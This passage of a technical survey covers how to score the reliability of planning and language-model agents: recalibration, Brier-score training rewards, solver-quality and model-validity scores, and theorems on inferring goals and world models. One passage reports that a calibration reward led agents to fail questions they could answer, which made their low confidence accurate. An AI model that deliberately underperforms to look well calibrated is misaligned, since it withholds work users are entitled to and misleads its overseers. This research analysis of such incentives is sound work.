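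Israelsen and colleagues give no formula for the score, but they expect it to be low on a first attempt as well as after bad results. A plain success rate doesn't fit, since it is 100% after a single lucky run. A lower confidence bound would do better, and the earlier calculation for an agent that always fails can be adapted to one that always succeeds. At the 95% confidence level, such an agent has a true success probability of at least 5% after one attempt, 69% after eight and 95% after 64.

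Of the five scores, this one is probably the easiest to carry over to learned agents, because it needs only attempts and their results, not access to the agent's internals. An agent that repairs software can attempt hundreds of tasks overnight, and hidden tests label each result automatically. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) uses a public collection of 5,000 such attempts, made by ten models on the same 500 repairs. Robots produce results more slowly. A delivery truck, for example, makes a few runs a day, and a failed run can break something.

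The record has two weaknesses that more data doesn't fix. First, someone still has to decide which earlier tasks count as similar. Driving tasks can be matched by road, but software faults have no obvious equivalent. Second, the record covers only jobs that somebody approved. If a dispatcher always cancels jobs below 50% confidence, the record will never show whether those cancellations were right, so it is worth running a few of those jobs where a failure would do little harm.

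### Fitting a curve to the record

The simplest way to use a record is to find out how often the agent succeeded when it stated a given confidence, and to report that figure instead. Platt scaling does this with a smooth S-shaped curve. In the version used here, the input is the log-odds of the stated probability p:

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The fitting procedure chooses the two numbers a and b that make the recorded successes and failures most probable.

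Suppose an agent has attempted 20 jobs. It stated 90% on ten of them and succeeded on five. It stated 60% on the other ten and succeeded on two. The best fit has a = 0.77 and b = −1.70, and it turns 90% into 50% and 60% into 20%. If the agent now states 80% for a new job, s is 1.39, as + b is about −0.63, and the corrected confidence is 35%. A user offered the one-dollar contract from the earlier experiments would have accepted this job on the stated figure and should decline it on the corrected one. (Twenty jobs are too few in practice. Five successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.)

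Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the confidence estimates that GPT-5.2-Codex gave after seeing finished patches. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 without further calls to the model. Prompting the model to search for bugs had only reduced it to 0.30.

The 0.01 error is probably lower than it would be on new tasks. Kaddour and colleagues do not report testing the correction on tasks that were not used to fit it. On 100 new tasks with a true success rate of 35%, the observed rate would typically differ from 35% by about four percentage points through chance alone, so even a perfect correction would usually show an error of around 0.04, which is still far below 0.30.

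Platt scaling does not help a user choose between tasks, just as rescaling GPT-4.1's placements did not. As long as a is positive, the curve always rises and keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC of these estimates stays at 0.58. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same in *The Confidence Dichotomy* when they divided the log-odds by a constant (temperature scaling) for three small models on three sets of questions. In all nine cases, the calibration error fell and the AUROC did not change.

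When an agent's stated confidence barely separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail, a good correction has to give nearly the same estimate for every task. Most of the corrected estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex must therefore lie near its average success rate of 35%. A dispatcher working under the dollar contract would then decline nearly every job, which avoids an average loss of 30 cents per task but earns nothing from the 35 tasks the agent could have done.

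### When the tasks or the agent change

A fitted curve describes one agent on one mix of tasks. If the user moves the agent above to easier jobs, where it succeeds 70% of the time, the curve will still lower a stated confidence of 80% to 35%, and the user will cancel work worth doing.

How inaccurate a correction becomes depends on how much the new work differs from the work it was fitted on. In the comparison of small and large models on terminal tasks, each model's overconfidence differed by only two or three points between the two benchmarks, so a correction fitted on one would have been about right, on average, for the other. But a correction fitted to Claude Opus 4.5's answers to single questions would have been far too small for its software repairs.

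The tools an agent uses can raise or lower its overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues measured the average confidence of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions it answered wrongly. On factual questions, a version trained to search for information averaged 0.948, against 0.879 for the model answering from memory. On competition mathematics problems, a version trained to run Python code averaged 0.868, against 0.968 without code. They suggest this is because a faulty program returns an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats having searched as evidence that it found the answer. A correction curve fitted to an agent's programming record could therefore be badly wrong for its research tasks.

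FaMSeC also allows an agent to draw on the experience of other agents, which would help with a newly released model that has no record. Cao's audit tests a version of this idea in early outcome prediction, which *EarlyEval* (2026) defines as inferring an agent's final score from its partial run so that the remaining steps can be skipped. A predictor trains on the recorded runs of several agents, then monitors the runs of an agent it was not trained on. It has separate outputs for predicted success and predicted failure, and it stops the run when either reaches 0.95.

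For most pairs of new agents, the predictor's errors were similar. Cao measured the gap between the predictor's confidence when it stopped a run and the share of those predictions that came true, after adjusting for each agent's overall success rate. The median difference in this gap between two agents was 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 points for predicted failures. But the predictor's confidence was about 14 points too high when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and about 11 points too high when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Both errors persisted across changes in the training agents, the sample of tasks and the stopping threshold.

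A user who stops runs at 95% confidence expects one mistake in twenty, but with a gap of 14 points the rate would be nearly one in five. An average over all ten agents would hide these two cases, and nothing in the audit would have let a user guess beforehand which agents they would be. The two errors did not reappear on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, but that test was weak because the predictor never reached the confidence needed to predict a success for GPT-5 mini there. The adjustment for overall success rates also used the true rates, which a user wouldn't have for a new agent. A user will therefore probably need a few dozen labelled runs of the new agent on the new work.

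Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, are more optimistic about transfer. They fit a simple model to features of the agent's whole run, from its overall course to the stability of individual steps. Because the model uses more information than the agent's final stated confidence, it can change how tasks rank by confidence, and they report better calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks. They also report that the method works across domains without retraining, and that a general version had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, without having trained on it. These results are compatible with Cao's, since a method can do well on average and still be far off for a particular agent.

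### Rewarding the agent for an accurate forecast

Recalibration corrects a number after the agent has produced it. Developers can also use recorded results to train the agent to state a better number. Hathidara did this with the small Qwen2.5-7B agent, which has 7 billion parameters, by giving it a reward for the confidence c it stated at each step:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the whole attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single forecast. If the true probability of success is p, the agent receives 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. The average works out as

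expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c = p. If p is 0.3, an agent that states 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, one that states 0 earns 0.70, and one that states 0.9 earns 0.43. Statisticians call a reward with this property a proper scoring rule. The reward 1 − |c − Y| looks sensible but lacks this property. With the same p, stating 0.3 would earn 0.58 on average and stating 0 would earn 0.70, so the agent would do best to round its confidence to 0 or 1.

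The training method that Hathidara used provides the labels without extra work. It already has the agent attempt the same task several times, six in this case, and strengthens the behavior from the better attempts. Each attempt ends in success or failure, and that result becomes the Y for every step in the attempt. Nobody has to judge whether an individual step was correct, which would be difficult when there are many ways to finish a task.

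Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. If the agent states a confidence of 0.8 on the first step, it earns a reward of 0.96 in each successful attempt and 0.36 in each failed one, an average of 0.56. If it states one third, it earns 0.78 on average, the highest average possible with any single value. If the agent can see early signs that an attempt is going well, it can earn more by stating a higher confidence in those attempts. The training adds a separate reward for success, so the agent also has a reason to improve at the task.

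The reward Hathidara used in live training included an extra term to discourage the agent from collapsing all its estimates to 0 or 1. In one version, the term was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest when the stated confidence c is 0.5. This shifts the confidence that maximizes expected reward from p, the true chance of success, to (p + 0.2)/1.4. An agent that knows it has a 5.7% chance of success would therefore maximize its expected reward by stating 18%, so the reward encourages some overconfidence on hard tasks.

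### What the trained agent learned

Hathidara first trained the agent offline, on recorded runs from three environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (shopping on a simulated website). Each game had only one recording, so this version could not compare several attempts at the same game. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones.

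| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Stated confidence after training, with the effect of step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
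| Token entropy after training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |

Training clearly improved the ranking. The most confident 10% of steps belonged to successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. The WebShop result is less certain than it looks because its test data contained only around 20 successful steps.

The formula based on step number and output length still beat the trained agent on ALFWorld and TextWorld, so the agent might have learned little more than that long runs tend to fail. To test this, Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that those two quantities could explain. The remainder was informative after training but had been close to chance before it (0.534, 0.479 and 0.509).

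The last two rows concern token entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy means that the network strongly favours one token, so Hathidara counted it as confidence. Before training, this by-product of generating text predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence in all three environments. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor. On TextWorld and WebShop, entropy's score fell below 0.5, which means that entropy tended to be lower on steps that led to failure than on steps that led to success. (The ALFWorld figure of 0.660 comes from halfway through training, when stated confidence scored 0.689.) Average entropy fell about sixfold because training made the agent favour its next action much more strongly, whether or not the action was good.

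After every model update, engineers would have to recheck any confidence signal that depends on token probabilities, much as they have to refit a recalibration curve. An engineer might find that entropy predicts failure well and build an alarm on it, only for an update to reverse the relationship.

In live training on ALFWorld, with six attempts per task, the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, while the agent's success rate stayed at about 20%. Hathidara points out that much of this drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts run longer. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had a calibration error close to zero. Average confidence fell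 only to 16% in the versions with the extra term that favours 0.5, which is close to the 18% that is optimal under that reward.

The ranking of steps also improved. Over the first three steps of each attempt, where the step number is uninformative, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. It rose to 0.708 in a control that rewarded the agent only for writing its confidence in the right format.

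Hathidara then separated the effect of an easy task from that of an attempt that is going well. For comparisons between tasks, the AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only the largest gain was statistically clear. For comparisons between successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC started at 0.606 and ended between 0.585 and 0.661, with no detectable improvement. The agent had learned to recognise hard tasks but not bad attempts at tasks it could do.

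For a dispatcher, recognising hard tasks is the more useful skill. Training improved this most clearly at the first step, before the agent had received any response from the environment, raising the AUROC from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. In a separate check without random sampling, the untrained agent had stated 50% confidence at this step on all 64 tasks. But training mainly helped the agent recognise hard tasks earlier, since the untrained agent already sorted the tasks well after three steps. If a user had let it finish only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over those steps, 36% of the attempts would have succeeded, and the trained agents did no better.

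A supervisor deciding whether to interrupt a run needs the other skill, comparing attempts at the same task, and the evidence there is mixed. On TextWorld, live training improved this comparison by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three steps, but not over the whole run. The control for format was not enough to determine how much of the gain came from the calibration reward. On WebShop, the agent succeeded in less than 2% of live attempts, too few to measure any effect.

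### Calibration at the expense of accuracy

Hathidara's reward builds on earlier work with single answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the usual practice of giving a reasoning model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that rule a guess costs nothing, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. Their method, RLCR, subtracts the Brier score:

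reward = 1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one

where q is the stated confidence. One might fear that the model would give answers it knows to be wrong and state a confidence of 0, since that forecast is always accurate. Damani and colleagues prove that this does not pay. An answer with probability p of being correct, together with an honest confidence, earns p² on average, so a likelier answer always earns more. The proof needs a scoring rule with a bounded penalty. With a logarithmic rule, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct would earn about −0.31 on average, and a deliberately wrong one would earn 0.

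Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error was 0.03, against 0.37 for ordinary training, and its accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0%. On six other question sets, from school mathematics to graduate-level science, the error averaged 0.21, against 0.46 for ordinary training and 0.40 for the model before any training. The AUROC on those sets was 0.68, against 0.50 for ordinary training. The improvement in calibration carried over only in part, since the error on the unfamiliar questions was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. A separate network trained to judge the answers had slightly higher calibration errors, 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets.

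When Xuan and colleagues used the same reward to train agents that search for information, accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations of model and test, in one case from 43% to 22%. The proof still holds, but an average reward of p² for an answer with probability p of being correct is a weak incentive on hard questions. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct earns on average only 0.09 more than giving up, compared with 0.30 in ordinary training. Xuan and colleagues also note that correct and wrong answers both earn 0 when the agent reports zero confidence. Their own reward gives at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any wrong one, and adjusts for confidence only within those ranges.

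The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 factual questions of a kind it had not trained on.

| Training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| Correct answers and Brier score (as in RLCR) | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Separate ranges for correct and wrong answers | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |

The middle row has by far the best confidence scores, partly because the agent failed questions it could have answered, and an agent can easily predict failures that it causes. Anyone comparing calibration methods therefore needs the success rate as well as the calibration error. Hathidara's agent kept its success rate under a reward of nearly the same form, so a lower success rate is not inevitable.

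The separated reward also lowered calibration error when Xuan and colleagues replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia used in training with a live search service. They trained another agent the same way to solve mathematics problems with code. Its calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on a set of fairly easy problems and from 0.692 to 0.573 on problems from a 2024 competition, where its confidence was still nearly useless as a probability.

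All of these models are small by current standards. Xuan and colleagues used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and say they do not know how the effect changes with size. Hathidara repeated the live ALFWorld experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, and its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the 95% interval for the change (−0.016 to 0.073) included zero. Larger models start out with more varied skills and a different pattern of overconfidence, so the gain at 7 billion parameters is a poor guide to the gain in larger models. Most people who delegate work to the largest models also cannot retrain them, so they can only fit a curve to a log of results.

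## Scoring solver quality and model validity when neither is a separate part

A record of successes and failures doesn't show why an agent failed. The delivery truck may have lost its doughnuts because its search stopped too early or because its model put the gang in the wrong district, and an engineer would repair those faults differently. FaMSeC scores the search as solver quality and the model as model validity. In the truck's planner, an engineer can replace the solver without changing the model. That isn't possible with a neural network that learned both at once, so these two scores are harder to carry over than outcome assessment or past experience.

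### Comparing two solvers by their results

Solvers are hard to compare directly. Value iteration finds an action for every state, for example, while a tree search covers only the states it reaches. Israelsen and colleagues compare results instead. They simulate many deliveries with the policy from each solver, record the total reward of every run and measure how much the two sets of rewards differ. Their measure is the Hellinger distance H:

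H² = 1 − Σ √(P(r) Q(r))

Here P(r) and Q(r) are the shares of runs that end with reward r under the agent's own solver (the candidate) and the trusted solver. H is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if the two solvers have no reward in common. In their truck experiments, Israelsen and colleagues treat P and Q as bell curves, each described only by its mean and standard deviation. This is a rough approximation because the truck's rewards often form two peaks, one for deliveries and one for robberies.

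H shows neither which solver is better nor whether the difference matters. If two very consistent solvers earn 1 and 2 points, H is close to 1, but the gap is trivial when rewards on other jobs run from −1,000 to 1,000. The full score therefore adds a sign and a scale:

M = ± H √( |μ_C − μ_T| / (r_H − r_L) )

I_S = 2 / (1 + e^(−5M))

The candidate's average reward is μ_C and the trusted solver's is μ_T. M is positive if the candidate's average is higher and negative if it is lower. The highest and lowest rewards in the trusted solver's training data are r_H and r_L. The final score I_S runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the two solvers are equally good. Israelsen and colleagues chose the square root because it gave reasonable results in their trials.

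(Two details in the 2024 account look like misprints. It has μ_T − μ_C where the formula above has μ_C − μ_T, which would favour the worse solver, and Israelsen and colleagues had the order right in 2018. Both papers also divide M by 5 instead of multiplying. That would keep the score between 0.90 and 1.10 for every M from −1 to 1, although the score is supposed to come close to its limits there.)

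The table gives scores from a made-up example in which one candidate faces one trusted solver at two settings of a task.

| Range of rewards, r_H − r_L | Setting where the candidate's average is lower | Setting where the candidate's average is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.667 | 1.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 1.291 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 1.739 |
| 0.005 | 0.000 | 1.995 |

The solvers and their rewards are the same in every row, but changing the range moves the candidate's score from 0.667 (slightly worse than the trusted solver) to 0.002 (useless). The range depends on which jobs the engineers include in the training data. If they add a huge road network where the truck can wander for hundreds of steps and lose 100 on each, the range widens and every candidate's score moves towards 1. A dispatcher therefore can't interpret a score of 0.667 without knowing what other jobs are in the data.

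The score does change with the solver when the job stays the same. On a network of 13 junctions, Israelsen and colleagues varied how many moves ahead the tree search looked, with a depth of 9 as the trusted reference. Depths of 6 to 10 were about as good as the reference, and depths of 1 to 3 were much worse. On a network of 45 junctions with a reference depth of 25, only depths of 22 and 28 came close. A depth of 1 still scored 0.83, better than depths of 4 to 19. They suggest that a medium-depth search finds enough danger to make the truck hesitate and lose reward by waiting.

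### A version for tasks with a yes-or-no result

Most benchmarks for language-model agents record only success or failure. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the candidate's chance of success and q the reference's. The sum in the Hellinger distance then has two terms:

H² = 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q))

The range of rewards is 1, so the scale no longer depends on which other jobs are in the data.

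GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of Kaddour's software repairs. If a stronger reference agent would complete 60% of them, then p = 0.35 and q = 0.60, which gives an H² of 0.032 and an H of 0.178. The averages differ by 0.25, so M is −√0.25 × 0.178 = −0.089, and GPT-5.2-Codex scores 0.78. If the stronger agent is the candidate and GPT-5.2-Codex the reference, the score is 1.22.

A score of 0.78 makes the difference between the agents look modest. Under the dollar contract, the weaker agent loses 30 cents per task on average and the stronger one gains 20, so a user should accept the contract only with the stronger agent. The two success rates, 35% and 60%, would be more useful to that user than the score.

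The score is easier to interpret in extreme cases. On the token-auth-websocket task, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26, which gives Qwen3.5-9B a score of about 0.065. Two agents that always fail would each have a score of 1 and an outcome score of −1. A user who saw those two scores would know that switching to the reference agent wouldn't help.

The success rates have to come from the job in question or very similar ones, and from more than a few attempts. With eight attempts by each agent, the difference between success rates of 35% and 60% has a standard error of 24 percentage points, about as large as the difference. With 32 attempts each, the standard error is still 12 points.

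### What counts as the solver

Israelsen and colleagues define solver quality to include learning, such as whether the training data suited the problem. The score can therefore be used for learned policies, whose nearest equivalent to a solver is the training run. An evaluator can take the best version of a policy as the trusted reference and score the others against it. The eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT in the PrimeSim study had simulated success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%, and the weakest scores 0.35 against the strongest. The score measures the training as a whole, so it can't show whether a weaker policy misperceives the scene or chooses bad movements.

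In a language-model agent, the solver could be the model, the setup around it (its prompt, tools and rules for what earlier text it can see) or the reasoning budget. An evaluator can vary any of these while keeping the task fixed.

Replacing the model changes almost everything at once. GLM-5.2 probably knows more about software than Qwen3.5-9B, reads instructions better, and is better at working out what to do next. Comparisons between closely related models are easier to interpret. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 42% of the time and Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of it, succeeded 55% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B therefore scores 0.92 against Tmax-9B, and the extra training accounts for the whole difference. But that training may have taught the model facts about terminals as well as better ways to solve problems.

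A change of setup is also hard to assign to a single factor. Rewriting the prompt affects how well the agent understands what the user wants, which is part of intent alignment. The tools and the rules for keeping earlier text determine what the agent can observe. An agent that can no longer see an error message from 40 steps ago may act on a false picture of the repository, which would be a model validity problem in FaMSeC.

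The reasoning budget is the closest equivalent to the truck's search depth. It can be a limit on the hidden text that a model writes before it answers, or a limit on tool calls, such as the 70 that Barkan and colleagues allowed. Changing the budget leaves the network, instructions and tools the same. But an agent may use extra reasoning to notice that it misread the instructions or to remember how a library works, so the change can affect more than the solver.

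The truck experiments also show that the largest budget is not always best, since a depth of 1 beat depths of 4 to 19 on the larger network. Israelsen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a trusted solver might even be "abysmal", because it only has to serve as a reference. Scores well above 1 suggest that the reference is weak. An evaluator who wants the score to show how much room for improvement remains has to measure several budgets first and use the best as the reference.

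One experiment could show whether the budget mainly affects the solver. The evaluator would run the same 100 tasks at three budgets, with eight attempts each. At every budget, the agent would also restate the task in its own words and predict the results of some of its commands. If only the success rate rises with the budget, the budget mainly affects problem-solving. If the restatements and predictions improve too, a low solver-quality score might reflect a misunderstanding that more reasoning fixed.

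### Forecasting a stronger agent's results

The trusted solver is usually too slow to run on the truck. Israelsen and colleagues therefore ran theirs in advance on 341 randomly generated road networks. They then trained two neural networks to predict the average and spread of the solver's rewards on a new road network from features such as its transition probabilities. Before a job, the truck simulates only its own solver and compares the result with that prediction. The idea comes from computer science research on predicting how long an algorithm will take on a given problem.

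The same procedure would work for language-model agents. A stronger agent would attempt several hundred tasks many times, and a predictor would learn to estimate its success rate on a new task from the description. Attempting each of 341 tasks 32 times takes 10,912 runs, or up to about 2,700 hours of agent time at 15 minutes per run. Choosing the predictor's inputs is the harder part. For a road network, the number of junctions can be an input, but a software fault has only a written description and a code repository, and its difficulty may come from a detail in neither the title nor the first file.

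Asking the stronger model to estimate its own chance of success takes only one prompt, but its overconfidence makes the weaker agent look worse than it is. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 73% of its attempts at TBLite tasks, but its estimates averaged about 86%. Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded 42% of the time, gets a solver-quality score of 0.70 when compared with GLM-5.2's actual success rate and 0.49 when compared with its estimated one. A correction fitted to GLM-5.2's record would remove most of that error on average, but not on the individual tasks where a user most wants to know whether a stronger agent would do better.

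### Testing a model against what happens

Israelsen and colleagues treat model validity as a question of goodness of fit, or how well a model accounts for data. The truck logs every state, action and reward. If the designers defined these properly, the remaining question is how plausible the logged moves are under the transition model.

Suppose the model gives the truck a 0.7 chance of reaching the junction it steers for, and the log contains 100 such moves, of which 58 succeeded. The model predicts 70 successes with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the observed count is 2.6 standard deviations below the prediction. If the model were right, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time. An engineer should therefore suspect the model, regardless of how well the truck searches.

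A test like this needs logs, which don't exist before the first delivery in a new city. For that case, Israelsen and colleagues suggest formally checking that the model allows at least one safe route, and measuring the gap between a simulator and the real world. They also describe goodness of fit as an open problem when a neural network or a simulator replaces an explicit table of probabilities.

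The surprise index applies the same idea to a single observation during a run. It is the total probability of all outcomes that the model considers no more likely than the one that happened, so a low index means a large surprise. If the model gives four neighbouring junctions probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 and the truck ends up at the third, the index is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. It would be 0.05 at the fourth junction and 1 at the first.

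Conlon's simulated cargo robot recomputed its outcome score when it made a surprising observation, which takes much less computation than recomputing the score at every step. If the robot recomputes whenever the surprise index is 0.05 or lower, and that happens on one step in twenty under a correct model, a 30-step trip has a 79% chance of at least one false trigger. A lower threshold that triggers on one step in a thousand reduces that chance to 3%, but the robot will then miss smaller changes.

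### Surprise in learned models and language models

A world model that generates probabilities already computes something close to a surprise score. *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) builds on Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning method that learns a model of its environment. At each step, this model predicts the next observation, the reward and whether the episode will end, and training adjusts it to make the actual results as probable as possible. The training error on a new step therefore measures how unexpected that step was, and an engineer could monitor it after deployment. MUSE also adds an output for outcome assessment, which predicts whether the agent will finish the task and in which fifth of the allotted time, but does not test the model.

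Camera images make surprise harder to interpret. A new tablecloth changes thousands of pixels but may not affect whether the robot can lift a cup, while a cup glued to the table looks normal until the robot pulls on it. Xu and colleagues' detector flags unusual observations, so it would react to the tablecloth. A model-validity score should detect the glue by comparing the predicted result of the robot's action with the actual result.

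Some model-free policies can support a limited check of model validity. The incongruity measure from the StarCraft II study needs only a value estimate, so it detects changes in how well the run is going. It stays near zero if the world behaves unexpectedly without affecting the expected reward.

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might read next, so engineers with access to those probabilities could score how surprising each tool result is with little extra computation. But the raw probability is a poor measure. For example, a command might print a temporary file name of eight random letters and digits, followed by the word "failed", to which the model had given a probability of 0.1. On the usual logarithmic scale, the file name contributes about 29 units of surprise and "failed" contributes 2.3. The surprise index handles this case better. All the file names are equally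 likely, so the actual one has an index of 1. If "passed" was the only alternative to "failed", the index for "failed" is 0.1.

Users without access to token probabilities can have the agent write down a prediction before each command, for example an 85% chance that the file exists or that a function returns a list. The tool's output shows within seconds whether the prediction was right, so no person has to grade it. If 50 such predictions average 85% and 30 of them come true, the shortfall of 25 percentage points is about five times the standard error. One long run might produce dozens of these predictions but only one result for the whole task.

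The predictions have to be about the environment, not the agent's own work. If an agent predicts that its patch will pass the tests and the patch fails, the agent may have misunderstood the code or written a bad patch. A prediction about which version of a library is installed doesn't have this ambiguity.

A separate world model could make the predictions instead. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that predicts the next state of a text environment from its current state and an action. The paper explores both using this model as an outside simulator and unifying it with the agent. Only the unified arrangement bears on the agent's own model validity, because the agent might have predicted correctly where an outside simulator was wrong.

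A good average fit can also hide the errors that matter. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents may not need accurate models everywhere, but do need them for the transitions that decide whether a task succeeds. A truck's model might be right about 98% of all moves and wrong about the one bridge where the gang waits. A useful validity score would therefore give more weight to the steps the job depends on, which requires identifying those steps first.

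The model-validity score also has to specify what the model represents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things, and that a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. A video generator that produces excellent pictures could therefore deserve a low score for one job and a high score for another.

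### What behaviour alone leaves open

The methods so far all compare versions of an agent or collect its predictions. Users would find it simpler to infer an agent's parts from watching what it does. Two groups of researchers have proved results about such inferences that seem to conflict.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They treat a person as a reward function (what the person wants) combined with a planner (the process, rational or not, that turns wants into actions). They assume the observer knows exactly how the environment works and what the person would do in every state, but not how that behavior divides into planner and reward.

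Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the proof holds even if the observer already knows all of the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the doughnut truck always parks near the gang and gets robbed. Several explanations fit equally well:

- The truck is trying to deliver the doughnuts, and its planner is terrible.
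- It is trying to get robbed, and its planner is excellent.
- It has no aim at all, and its planner produces this route regardless.

People reject the last two as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and some absurd pairs contain almost nothing else. One example is a reward of 1 for exactly the actions the agent takes, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner's treatment of it yields the same behaviour at almost the same length. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply.

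For FaMSeC, this means that behaviour can't distinguish intent alignment from solver quality. The same robbed truck could result from an incompetent agent with the right goal or a capable agent with the wrong one. The proof also works with a world model in place of the reward, since a planner can ignore its model just as it can ignore its goal. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether an agent failed because its model was bad or because it used a good model badly.

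### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. They also give a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's choices.

The procedure offers the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a truck reaches the junction it steers for, and the true figure is 0.7. The observer gives the truck a goal that it can achieve by turning left now and then succeeding in at most k of 100 attempts to reach the junction, or by going straight now and then succeeding in more than k of 100. The truck's next move commits it to one of the two.

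If k is 60, the chance of at most 60 successes is about 2%, so a competent truck goes straight. If k is 80, the chance of at most 80 successes is about 99%, so it turns left. The observer repeats the question with different values of k and finds that the truck changes its choice near 70. The truck never has to make the 100 attempts. About seven well-chosen values of k between 0 and 100 are enough to find the switch.

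The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent observes everything. The agent's choices contain no randomness. For every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Under these conditions, the error in each extracted probability P is at most

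√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.07. It rises to 0.23 if goals have at most ten steps. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal concerns the next state, an agent can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities. The guarantee also doesn't cover a robot policy that has learned only to close a drawer, because that policy doesn't pursue a wide range of goals.

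The paper's experiments used a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the assumption about δ. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to reach goals with more steps.

Language-model agents choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions. For agents that choose at random in a fully observed environment, the result requires δ to be below one half. An agent that completes 35% of tasks that a perfect agent would always complete has a δ of at least 0.65, so the result doesn't apply to it. Both papers also assume a fixed, finite list of states, which text environments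 don't have.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't contradict this theorem, because the two start from different information. Planning uses a world model and a goal to produce behaviour. Richens and colleagues solve for the world model given the behaviour and the goal, while Armstrong and Mindermann solve for the goal given the behaviour and the environment. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent is competent, which is the kind of extra assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

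### What this means for separate scores

The extraction procedure doesn't yield a model-validity score, because under its assumptions the model it recovers is always close to the truth. An agent with a bad model would fail on some of the goals, so the guarantee would no longer apply. The theorem therefore guarantees the model's accuracy only when the agent is already known to succeed, but a user needs a validity score mainly when that is in doubt.

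Richens and colleagues describe a variation that comes closer. If the agent chooses almost optimally according to its own beliefs, correct or not, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, and an evaluator could compare them with logs to get a true validity score. However, the evaluator has to assume that the agent plans well, which is what the solver-quality score is supposed to measure. If the planner is poor, its mistakes show up as false beliefs.

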